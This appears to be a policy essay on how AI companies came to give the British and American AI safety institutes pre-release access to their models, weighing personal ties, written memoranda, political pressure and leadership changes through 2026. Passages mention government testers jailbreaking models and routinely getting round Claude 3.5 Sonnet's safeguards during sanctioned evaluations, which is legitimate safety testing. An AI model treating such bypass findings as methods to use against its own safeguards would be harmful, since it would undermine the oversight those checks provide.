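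This worked because firms wanted repeat orders and a good reputation, and because their employees had personal ties. Salesmen and purchasing agents had often known each other for five to 25 years, and engineers from the two firms helped one another with technical problems. Some managers thought that a very detailed contract would damage such a relationship, because each side would then do only what the contract required. The 2025 tests were similar in that OpenAI built new configurations as the British results came in, which a contract signed in May could hardly have listed.

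Personal relations did not remove the need for contracts, however. Macaulay found that companies were more likely to plan carefully when the work was complex and long, or when failure could do great damage. Testing an unreleased model meets both conditions, so it is unsurprising that OpenAI gave CAISI access to GPT-5 under a "newly signed, updated agreement". Macaulay also observed that friendship and hopes of future business lose their influence once a relationship ends. He called his findings tentative and warned of sampling bias, and they may apply less well to a public institute than to a machinery buyer.

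In 1985 Granovetter introduced the idea of "social embeddedness", later defining it as the extent to which economic action depends on ties and institutions that are not themselves economic. An old friendship between a tester and an engineer is one such tie. People usually trust what they have learned from their own dealings with someone more than that person's general reputation, because it is easy to get and more detailed. The friendship may also make cheating harder. But trust also creates opportunities for betrayal, since a trusted tester sees material that a stranger would never receive.

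In 2002 the economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy formally modeled relational contracts. In their theory, an informal promise holds only if each side expects to gain more from continuing the relationship than from breaking the promise now. Such a promise can depend on things both sides observe but could not prove in court, such as whether a tester was helpful or an engineer answered questions fully.

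### An illustrative model of the decision to share

The same reasoning can be reduced to a small calculation. The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented to show how the parts fit together. They are not estimates for any company. A company shares a model if

B + dV ≥ pL

B is the immediate benefit of the test, such as expert help in finding weaknesses. V is the value of future cooperation with the institute, and d is the chance that the relationship lasts long enough for that cooperation to happen. p is the chance of a leak, and L is the harm it would do. Suppose B is 2, V is 10 and L is 100.

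A personal tie can lower p, because a company that trusts the tester may think a leak less likely. It can also raise d, because the company may expect the relationship to last. The table shows the two effects separately and together.

| Situation | p | d | B + dV | pL | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal tie | 0.05 | 0.8 | 10 | 5 | Shares |
| No tie | 0.08 | 0.3 | 5 | 8 | Refuses |
| Trusted with secrets, but unlikely to stay in contact | 0.05 | 0.3 | 5 | 5 | Just shares |
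| Less trusted, but likely to stay in contact | 0.08 | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | Shares |

With these numbers, either effect alone is enough. The third row could describe an institute whose well-connected official has just left. If the company still trusts the institute's security, it is exactly at the threshold for sharing, and a small further loss of confidence would make it refuse.

Without a personal tie, the company would be 3 worse off for sharing the model, but there are other ways to close that gap. An institute skilled enough to raise the immediate benefit from 2 to 5 would get the model, as would one whose security record lowered the chance of a leak to 0.05. A government could also secure access by making the company at least 3 worse off for refusing, through a legal penalty or the loss of something else the company wants.

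The calculation also suggests why a stranger might get ordinary use of a model but not its internal documents. The company would accept a possible loss of up to 200 with the tie, because 5 per cent of 200 is 10, but only up to 62.5 without it. A leak from a chat window might cause a loss below 62.5, while a leak of the reduced-safeguard version or the weights could cause a far larger one.

The model leaves out the institute's own incentives. An institute that leaked one company's secrets could lose access to every company, so its wish to run future tests should itself make a leak less likely. The model also leaves out disagreement within the company. An engineer may be eager to work with a former colleague while the company's lawyers or chief executive want to refuse, and they may estimate the same risk differently.

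Finally, a company's home government can penalize sharing a model with a foreign institute. With the tie intact, the company's benefit from sharing exceeds the expected loss from a leak by 5, so a penalty above 5 makes it refuse even though it trusts the testers as much as before. In practice, too, close cooperation has not always secured access to the next model. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, a year after praising their work together.

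## Britain's first tests, 2023 to 2024

The British institute's first year is an early test of whether personal ties produced access, because journalists learned roughly which companies had given it a model.

### A promise made before the testers arrived

According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Prime Minister Sunak met three chief executives in Downing Street in May 2023: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He got each of them to promise his government pre-release access. Neither Hogarth nor Leung had joined by then, so their ties to the companies can't explain the promise, although those ties could have affected how the companies kept it.

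In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models. The two sides had negotiated that phrase but not the technical details. Officials did not yet know whether they would receive the weights, run models on secure government hardware, or get only a link to a company's computers, where its employees could watch the tests.

The government asked for the weights and the companies refused, partly because other governments would then want them too. Relations became strained. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. The two sides also compromised on monitoring. The companies would not log the institute's tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers would enter harmless substitutes instead of classified information.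 Irving told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice about a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

In early 2024, companies that had volunteered for testing still wanted to know how long it would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024).

### What Politico reported in April 2024

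Politico's report came out about five months after the Bletchley summit. Four unnamed people "close to the matter" told Politico that OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute access to the new models they were about to release. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without a British test beforehand. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that, according to the report, only Google DeepMind had given pre-release access.

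Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company was working with the institute on how government testing might operate. He called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Neither disputed, in the remarks Politico quoted, that the British institute was still waiting. Other people at the laboratories worried that testing could leak intellectual property or delay a launch.

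The story spread quickly, but much of the repetition added no evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) repeated the charge in May and credited "recent reporting". Later that month, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also found that the AI Safety Institute had been unable to get some developers' models, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee asked the next government to identify the companies that had refused, so it probably had no complete list. Its finding may be independent of Politico's, but the public summaries do not give its source.

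People also disagreed about whether the companies had broken a promise. According to Wired-Gov, the committee's chair said Bletchley had produced an agreement to submit new models. The public Bletchley texts are much vaguer. After readers challenged the Center for AI Safety's newsletter on this point, one of its writers replied that the companies had probably violated the spirit of an informal agreement, but not "specific concrete commitments released in writing".

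### Companies with ties that did not share

A strong version of the claim about personal ties is that having a company's former senior employee at the institute was enough to secure access to that company's unreleased models. The table lists the known ties and what each company reportedly did.

| Company | Known tie to the institute in April 2024 | Access according to Politico | Pre-release tests reported by January 2025 |
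|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Irving, a former employee | Yes | Gemini Ultra (unnamed sources) |
| OpenAI | Leung and Irving, former employees | No | o1 |
| Anthropic | Hogarth, a former shareholder; Irving, reportedly a past co-author of Amodei | No | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original and upgraded |
| Meta | None known | No | None |

The strong claim fits OpenAI worst. Leung, soon to be the institute's chief technology officer, had left the company six months before Politico's report, yet if Politico was right, OpenAI had still not shared its next model. Irving had only just started at the institute, so he had had little time to change anything.

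Anthropic poses a different problem for the claim because it provided a model by June, months before the o1 test, although no former Anthropic employee is known to have been among the institute's leaders. Meta also had contacts in the British government through Clegg, a former deputy prime minister. His contacts were in politics rather than among the testers, but he still preferred the American institute despite having them.

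These cases are evidence against a tie guaranteeing access, but they do not rule out a smaller effect. OpenAI cooperated later, and a former colleague may have shortened the delay or improved the terms. Google DeepMind, which reportedly shared first, was also Irving's most recent employer. But testing had begun before he arrived, and four companies are too few to separate his influence from other differences between them.

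### A private denial

A second-hand account contradicts the Politico report. A participant in an online discussion wrote that people at the institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called the report "very wrong". The participant said that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before release, but that the insiders could not say more because information about unreleased models was secret. The participant did not name the insiders or say which of the two companies was involved.

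That excuse is plausible. A company that confirmed a test would also reveal that a new model existed and was close to release, and the institute used code names to prevent such leaks. Tests could stay secret for a long time. In January 2025, almost a year after Google released Gemini Ultra, TIME became the first to report that the institute had tested the model before release, citing three unnamed people. Two of them said the test had found no significant risks beyond those already known.

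Some later reporting fits Politico's account better. When Anthropic launched the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Hersey (2024) wrote in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* that it was "understood to be only the second model submitted" since the institute's foundation, and that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were understood to have supplied any. If that count is correct, the insiders could have been right in April only if Anthropic had already handed over its June model. Clark's remark that the company was still working out how such testing might operate makes that unlikely. But Hersey gave no named source for the count, and secrecy could have misled his sources as easily as Politico's.

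The dispute may also be partly about what "pre-release access" means. One person might count a short trial through a chat window, while another might count only a completed evaluation. Without dates, contracts or logs, an outsider cannot tell whether the two sides were describing different facts or judging the same facts differently.

### How many of the 16 models were unreleased

In May 2024 the institute published its first test results, all for models already available to the public. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* counted five models, but the institute later gave the number as four. It did not name the models, but found that all were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks and that none could complete long tasks without human supervision. The results show what the team could do, but are almost no evidence that laboratories trusted it, because anyone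 can test a public model.

In November, UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* gave a larger total of 16 models and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the institute. The total included both pre-release tests and tests of public models, and the institute did not say how many there were of each. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reported that officials said an OpenAI model was among the 16, but that does not show whether they tested it before launch.

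TIME reported at least three pre-release tests, of Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that year, and the institute tested both in advance, so a better minimum for 2024 is four unreleased versions. Anthropic or the institutes confirmed three of those tests, while the evidence for the Gemini Ultra test comes from unnamed sources. OpenAI released o1 about three weeks after the institute announced its total of 16 models, so that total may not include o1. It is unclear whether the remaining 12 or 13 models were tested before release, though four or five of them were probably part of the May exercise.

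A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave a total of more than 30 models, which again appears to combine both kinds of test. Neither total is a reliable count of how often companies trusted the institute with an unreleased model.

### From a British test to joint tests

Anthropic confirmed in its June 2024 launch announcement for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the British institute had completed a pre-deployment evaluation of the model. The institute passed its results to the US AISI under a memorandum of understanding between the two governments. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute two months after the announcement, so those agreements cannot explain the British institute's access.

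The access may have been shallow. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post of the same month with the same title, noted that Anthropic described the tested copy as "near-final" and mentioned no special access for the British testers. The post inferred that they had only the most basic kind, and observed that Google DeepMind had let outside testing groups turn down or switch off safety protections. This inference rests on Anthropic's silence, though Anthropic had some reason to advertise deeper access if it had given it. Testing a "near-final" copy is also a problem because, as the Ada Lovelace Institute had pointed out in May, small changes after a test can alter a model's behaviour.

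The two institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before its release on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes separate but complementary tests of biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Both teams compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models and gave Anthropic their findings before the launch.

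The British testers used 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them privately developed. The model solved 36 per cent of those at the "apprentice" level, against 29 per cent for the best comparison model. On the Americans' 40 public challenges, it solved 32.5 per cent, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model. NIST cautioned that small differences could fall within the margin of error. Both teams got round the safeguards they tested, the British "routinely". The British institute did not publish its biology results. Both institutes called all their findings preliminary because time and resources had been limited.

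They did the same with OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Apart from Meta, Politico's sources had described two companies as holding back, and by then the British institute had tested unreleased models from both. It had also gained an American partner with signed agreements, so these joint tests are poor evidence that British ties in particular had influence.

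### Other reasons for the delays

The best-supported explanation for the slow start is that the terms of access were not settled. Clark described the difficulty on the record, and TIME's account of the arguments over weights and logging shows that it was real. Even a willing company could reasonably wait until it knew who would see its model and what would follow from a bad result. This does not explain why Google DeepMind shared earlier, unless it accepted uncertainty that the others would not.

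The institute was also small. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) put its research team at two dozen people in February, and Computer Weekly reported just over 30 staff in London in May. The Financial Times had reported that companies wanted the institute to work faster. Limited capacity could make a company reluctant to risk its launch date, but it is a less convincing reason for giving no access at all, since the institute tested four or five public models that spring.

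Meta openly preferred the American institute. A spokesperson told Politico that Meta was an American company and should have to comply only with American rules. The same preference might explain OpenAI's timing, because its published British test was a joint one that followed its agreement with the Americans. This explanation fits Anthropic less well, because Anthropic went to the British institute first.

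Google DeepMind is part of an American company, but its headquarters are in London, which made meetings easier and gave it more to lose from a quarrel with the British government. The institute evidently thought distance mattered, because in May it announced an office in San Francisco, partly to get closer to Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind had both proximity and personal ties to the institute, so its early cooperation cannot show which mattered more.

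Companies might also have cooperated in the hope of avoiding a law or influencing its terms. UKTN (2023) reported that on the day Sunak announced his testing plan, Labour promised a binding requirement to submit new models for independent tests. Anthropic's first British test came shortly before the election that Labour won in July 2024. But no company is known to have given this as its reason. In November, Hersey (2024) noted in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that the government appeared to be moving away from compulsory testing. The institutes still tested o1 before its release, although the threat of a law seemed to be fading by the end of the year.

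"We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". He was explaining why the institute had to stay on good terms with the companies, a pressure that a chief scientist who had never worked at one would also have faced.

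## What the written agreements added

The disputes that slowed the first British tests were mostly about terms, such as whether a company could log the testers' questions and what would happen if the testers found a fault. A signed agreement can settle these terms once, so the two sides need not argue about them before each launch. Even a memorandum of understanding can do this, although it only states intent and courts usually do not enforce it.

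A written agreement can name the office that a laboratory should call when a new model is nearly ready. It can also set out who may see the model, how many days the testers get, who owns the test questions and who may publish the results. The laboratory's lawyers may then be willing to approve a test without judging the individual tester.

A written agreement also attaches the commitment to offices, so it can outlast the people who negotiated it. The parties to DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) are the British technology secretary, "acting on behalf of the Crown", and Google LLC. (DSIT, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the British institute's parent department.) Liz Kendall signed it as secretary. Her predecessor, Peter Kyle, had signed the earlier memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, and none of the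 three lapses when a minister leaves the post.

Britain published the full text of those three memoranda. The American institute described its agreements only in announcements, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these practical matters the agreements settle.

### OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US AISI announced a memorandum with each of the two companies. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum established a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to give the companies feedback on safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

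The new memoranda were firmer than the White House commitments of July 2023, which a company could have met by hiring consultants. The memoranda specified that a government institute would receive access to models before release. FedScoop likewise wrote that the agreements "go deeper" than the commitments, which 16 companies had accepted by then.

But a framework for receiving models does not clearly oblige companies to provide them, and the announcement did not define "major". A company could argue that an upgrade sold under an old name is not a major new model. Anthropic did not make that argument about its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both institutes tested within two months of the signing.

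The announcement did not mention model versions with reduced safeguards, confidentiality, intellectual property or a minimum number of days for testing. It gave no end date or withdrawal procedure. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* contrasted the voluntary memoranda with a Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have penalised violations. Either side could therefore probably have withdrawn with few legal consequences, unless the unpublished text contains stricter terms.

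### New terms under a new administration

Both agreements remained in place after the change of president in January 2025 and the departure of Elizabeth Kelly, the director who had announced them, though they were updated. In May 2026 a Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios that the two partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

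The government said it had renegotiated the partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, but it did not say which terms had changed. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the plan directs CAISI to lead assessments of models that bear on national security. Judging from the plan, the new terms probably put more weight on hacking and weapons.

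The date of the renegotiation is also uncertain. News reports presented it alongside the new agreements signed in May 2026, but OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had tested GPT-5 under an updated agreement. OpenAI may have renegotiated once, well before the public announcement, or it may have renegotiated twice.

The written agreements seem to have helped continuity. Incoming officials who disliked the institute's old emphasis could amend them instead of starting over with two companies. It is less clear that testing would have stopped without the agreements, since both companies were describing the tests as useful to themselves.

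### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI extended its agreements to three more companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and "targeted research". It describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing commercial AI systems, so a company has an office to approach even if it knows nobody there.

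The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. Those agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. A company that signs therefore accepts testers it may never have met. Knowing one or two people at CAISI would give it limited reassurance, and it would depend more on whatever written rules cover secrecy.

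NIST wrote that developers "frequently" provide models with safeguards reduced or removed. This is useful evidence of company practice, but it does not show that any agreement requires it or which companies have done it. NIST again did not say how long the agreements last or how a party could leave, only that they were drafted flexibly enough to respond to rapid advances in AI.

Microsoft said in its own post, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, that it would work with NIST on better methods for adversarial assessment, which it compared with stress-testing airbags and brakes. The two would develop shared datasets and procedures that other teams could reproduce. The post mentions tests of Microsoft's frontier models but does not say how early CAISI would get them, so the promise of access before release comes from NIST's announcement.

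An agreement with CAISI does not guarantee that CAISI will run the government's most important tests. The voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is separate from these agreements. In August, OpenAI said it had asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's specialists at the centre of any cybersecurity testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). The request suggests that OpenAI's agreement had not already secured that role for them.

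Tom's Hardware noted in May that CAISI had no permanent legal standing and that Congress had not passed any of the draft bills to provide it. An agreement with an office protects access when staff change, but offers less protection if the office is closed or reorganised.

### What "more than 40" evaluations includes

NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that "remain unreleased". This is the firmest official statement that companies gave CAISI access to models the public could not use, but it does not include the number of such models.

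The total also mixes different kinds of work. NIST gave it directly after describing evaluations before release, assessments after release and other research, and did not divide the figure among them or name any models. The number of models tested may be smaller than the number of evaluations, because a team can test the same model once for hacking and again for biology.

CAISI has also published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. NIST's wording suggests that its total excludes this evaluation and covers only work done under agreements with developers, but this is not certain. Tests under the three new agreements can account for little of the total, because NIST gave the figure on the day it announced them.

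### The British memoranda

The British texts are public but promise much less about testing. Dario Amodei and Kyle signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February 2025. Most of it concerns public services, such as using Anthropic's products to help people find government information online. On security, the two sides would "continue their research collaboration" through Anthropic's partnership with the UK AISI, but the memorandum does not promise access to models before release.

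The same is true of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, published on 21 July 2025. It covers the use of AI in government, possible investment in infrastructure and an exchange of technical information. The exchange "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with the institute through a new information-sharing programme.

Google DeepMind's memorandum, published on 11 December 2025, comes closest to a promise of access. The company agrees to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models", a phrase almost as vague as the "early or priority access" that companies pledged in 2023. The memorandum also offers British scientists "priority access" to the company's research tools, including AlphaEvolve and AlphaGenome, which suggests that "priority" need not mean "before release". It does not mention a version with reduced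 safeguards or a minimum testing period.

On the same day, Google DeepMind announced a second memorandum, this time with the institute itself. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that the company would share "proprietary models, data and ideas" to speed up joint research. The topics include ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, AI's effects on users' wellbeing and its possible economic impact. They said this broadened the partnership from testing to research. By their account, the company had worked with the institute on testing its most capable models since November 2023, two years before either memorandum.

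Anthropic and OpenAI also each supplied a model for a British test before signing a memorandum with the British government, Anthropic eight months before and OpenAI seven. The memoranda therefore cannot have secured that early access. But they refer to existing partnerships with the institute and allow for separate binding agreements, so the companies may have signed unpublished confidentiality terms.

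On the day it signed with CAISI in May 2026, Microsoft also announced a partnership with the UK AISI. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) described the British agreement as "similar" to the American one. But AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* mentions only research on evaluating dangerous capabilities, on safeguards and on how chatbots behave with users in sensitive situations. According to Microsoft's post, the company would also work with the two institutes to test its models. Neither document includes a promise of pre-release access for AISI.

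The table compares the main agreements.

| Agreement | What is public | Access before release | Reduced-safeguard versions | Duration and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | Announcement | Yes, for "major new models" | Not mentioned | Not stated |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Announcement | Yes | "Frequently" provided in practice | Not stated |
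| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Full text | Not promised | Not mentioned | No end date or exit clause |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Full text | Not promised | Not mentioned | No end date or exit clause |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Full text | "Priority" access, timing not stated | Not mentioned | 36 months, no exit clause |
| UK AISI with Microsoft, May 2026 | Announcements | Not promised | Not mentioned | Not stated |

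Under their own terms, all three published British agreements are voluntary and "not legally binding". A party can leave by ceasing to cooperate, and the 36 months in Google DeepMind's memorandum do not oblige either party to stay that long. Anthropic did not breach its memorandum when it decided in September 2026 to withhold a model from the British institute, because the memorandum contained no promise to provide one.

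These documents also deal with business as well as security research. Google's covers a possible version of its Gemini models for government departments and another based on England's national curriculum. The memoranda include assurances about procurement. Under Google's, taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitions for contracts. A company hoping to sell to the government still had a commercial reason to sign, whatever it thought of the testers.

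### Ties, pressure and the 2026 signatures

OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute about 20 months before Microsoft and Google DeepMind, although Microsoft and Google had made the same public commitments in July 2023. Personal ties might explain part of the gap. Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety in August 2024, had worked at OpenAI, and the non-profit he co-founded had tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

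Anthropic and OpenAI had other reasons to sign early. Anthropic already supported the institute's parent agency, NIST, having called in 2023 for an extra $15 million for its AI safety work, according to SC Magazine. OpenAI had criticised the Californian bill, and when it announced its agreement, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level". TechRepublic read this as a criticism of the bill. A working federal arrangement would have been a convenient argument against a state law. But Google and Meta had also written to Californian lawmakers with concerns, and neither signed that summer, so opposition to the bill does not fully explain the early agreements.

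Personal ties explain the 2026 agreements less well. Press reports of the signing mention no former Microsoft or xAI employee at CAISI. The centre's director, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had also just left after four days in the job. CAISI still signed three new agreements that spring, which would be surprising if access depended on such people. However, CAISI publishes little about its staff, so there may be ties that outsiders do not know about.

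Concern about hacking is a better supported explanation. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would give selected partners its Mythos model so that they could strengthen their defences before a wider release, according to WCBI's later article *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Insurance Journal linked the May agreements to American officials' alarm at what the model could do. This explains why the government wanted more access, but the companies may have had different reasons for granting it. Microsoft named AI-driven cyberattacks among the risks it wanted to stay ahead of, and said that governments had national-security expertise it lacked. Of the other two companies, Google declined to comment and xAI did not immediately respond to the press.

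Political pressure may also have led the companies to sign. The day before the announcement, news outlets reported that the administration was considering reviews of new models before release; Tom's Hardware described the reviews as mandatory. The companies could hardly have negotiated their agreements overnight, but they may already have known what officials were considering. The government had wanted such agreements since at least July 2025, when it pledged to work with companies on vetting their models for national-security risks.

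The clearest sign of pressure came a few weeks later. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the administration was pushing Meta, the only large American developer still without an agreement, to submit its models. Sabah's *ABD’den Meta’ya denetim baskısı*, a Turkish summary of a Reuters report, quoted the company as saying that it would sign soon. Tom's Hardware had therefore overstated participation in May when it wrote that every major American laboratory was taking part. In 2024 Meta had cited its relationship with the American institute to justify its distance from the British one, yet two years later it still had no testing agreement with the Americans. By August Meta was among the companies that the White House invited to discuss its testing framework, but the invitation did not mean that it had signed with CAISI.

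Government contracts are a weaker explanation. In the week before the May signatures, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven AI companies to use their products on classified networks, and a company with such business would have good reason to please the government. But Anthropic was not among the seven. The Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, and the two sides were in court. Anthropic's agreement with CAISI still continued. No report of the May signatures says the Pentagon made testing a condition of its contracts.

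The prospect of compulsory reviews and alarm about hacking fit the timing of the May agreements best, and they fit Meta's case better than personal ties do. This conclusion is tentative because the companies presumably negotiated for some time before signing, and only Microsoft gave its reasons.

Ties between organisations may have mattered more than ties between people. In February 2026, less than three months before its British agreement, Microsoft joined OpenAI in funding the UK AISI's Alignment Project, which pays for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million to a fund of more than £27 million, which supports 60 projects in eight countries. Such funding gives a company regular contact with the institute even if none of the company's former employees work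 there. The institute also relies on companies whose models it tests to fund part of a flagship programme.

### What the British government will not disclose

In January 2026 the British government was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute access to their most recent models before deployment. The questioner stated that Google DeepMind had done so with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the responsible minister, replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models under test or on the access companies had granted. In the answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, he cited "commercial and security sensitivities" and added that the institute aims to publish results where it can. He neither confirmed nor corrected the statement about Gemini 3.

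The question was about models that were already out, so secrecy is harder to defend than it would be before release. Another reason for it could be that a list of the companies that had cooperated would also expose those that had not, whose goodwill the institute needs for the next test. Narayan did not say whether this was one of the sensitivities he had in mind.

To judge whether a company is keeping its word, an outsider needs to know which models the promise covered and when the institute received each one. The British memoranda do not specify the models, and the government will not disclose which models the institute received or when. Parliament has been told that more than 30 models were tested, and the US figure is more than 40 evaluations, but these totals do not show whether a particular company skipped testing before a particular launch.

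The companies disclose some of the testing themselves. OpenAI's system cards, for example, describe tests by both institutes. But a company has little reason to announce that it withheld a model or handed it over too late for a proper test. If a safety report does not mention the British institute, readers cannot tell whether the company refused, the institute had no time, or the test took place in secret. The government could remove much of that doubt by publishing, after each launch, the date the institute first received the model.

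## Changes of leadership at the American institute

Between February 2025 and July 2026, the American institute lost three directors, one of them after four days, and its name and mission changed. No company is known to have stopped supplying models during this period, which suggests that access did not depend on who was in charge. Much less is public about whether the tests remained as thorough and as quick.

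The only head of the institute with a known past at a frontier laboratory held the post for less than a week.

| Head | In post | Earlier career | Known job at a frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | White House adviser, financial technology | None |
| Collin Burns | 20 to 23 April 2026 (disputed) | AI research | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Energy Department, research non-profit | None |
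| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Dean of engineering at Purdue University | None |

Press accounts of the turnover in 2026 do not say who ran the institute in the 14 months between Kelly and Burns.

### Kelly's departure and the new mission

Kelly, who had overseen the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, left within weeks of President Trump's return to office, as the institute was losing much of its political backing. Trump had already revoked the Biden executive order that the institute was meant to support, and Insurance Journal reported that his plans for the institute were unclear.

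Both companies kept working with the institute after Kelly left. The best-documented tests from that period are those of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in July and August 2025, so any interruption in access to OpenAI's models lasted about five months at most. Access evidently could continue after a senior official left. But Kelly is not known to have worked at a laboratory, so her departure is weak evidence about what happens when a laboratory's former employee leaves the institute. The case of Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who led the institute's AI safety work under her, would be better evidence, but reports on the turnover focus on the directors.

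The institute's place in government changed less than Howard Lutnick's language suggested when he announced its new name in June 2025. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*), but NIST (2025) confirmed that the renamed centre would stay inside the agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The group had wanted the institute to survive and so had reason to describe the change favourably, but the tests of that summer support that description.

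The new mission added work on foreign competitors. In April 2026, the month Burns was removed, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Such evaluations show that the centre still had people who could test models, but not that companies were sharing unreleased ones. NIST also lists a joint exercise with the British institute under the names the two bodies used after June 2025, so their partnership outlasted the change too.

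### Collin Burns's four days

Burns had worked at OpenAI and had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, according to the LinkedIn profile that MeriTalk reporter Hansen consulted. This background could help a government institute deal with companies, because he probably knew whom to call at both and what a thorough test would require of them.

The Washington Post reported Burns's removal, citing unnamed sources. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which quotes the Post, says Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Two of the Post's sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. One of them added that some senior White House figures had not been briefed on his selection. Anthropic was then still in its legal dispute with the administration over limits on military use of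 its models.

The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published a milder account that same Thursday. Its correspondent, Mitchell, reported that the Commerce Department had chosen Burns and then selected Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Daily Signal first reported that Burns would leave CAISI but later withdrew that statement, which fits its account that he had never fully taken up the post.

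The two accounts are partly compatible, since a director can start on Monday and still be completing his paperwork on Thursday. They differ on who made the decision and whether Burns was already in charge. Later reporting favours the Post on both points. A June Wall Street Journal article, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reports that Burns had led CAISI for days when the White House abruptly asked him to resign. The Associated Press wrote in November that he lost the job within days of being hired. These reports may rely on some of the same sources as the Post.

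The motive for Burns's removal is less certain than the removal itself. The Commerce Department gave no reason, and the Journal attributed the link with the Anthropic dispute to what "some officials felt". His past at Anthropic remains the most likely reason, since the Daily Signal offered no other explanation and its article drew attention to his most recent employer.

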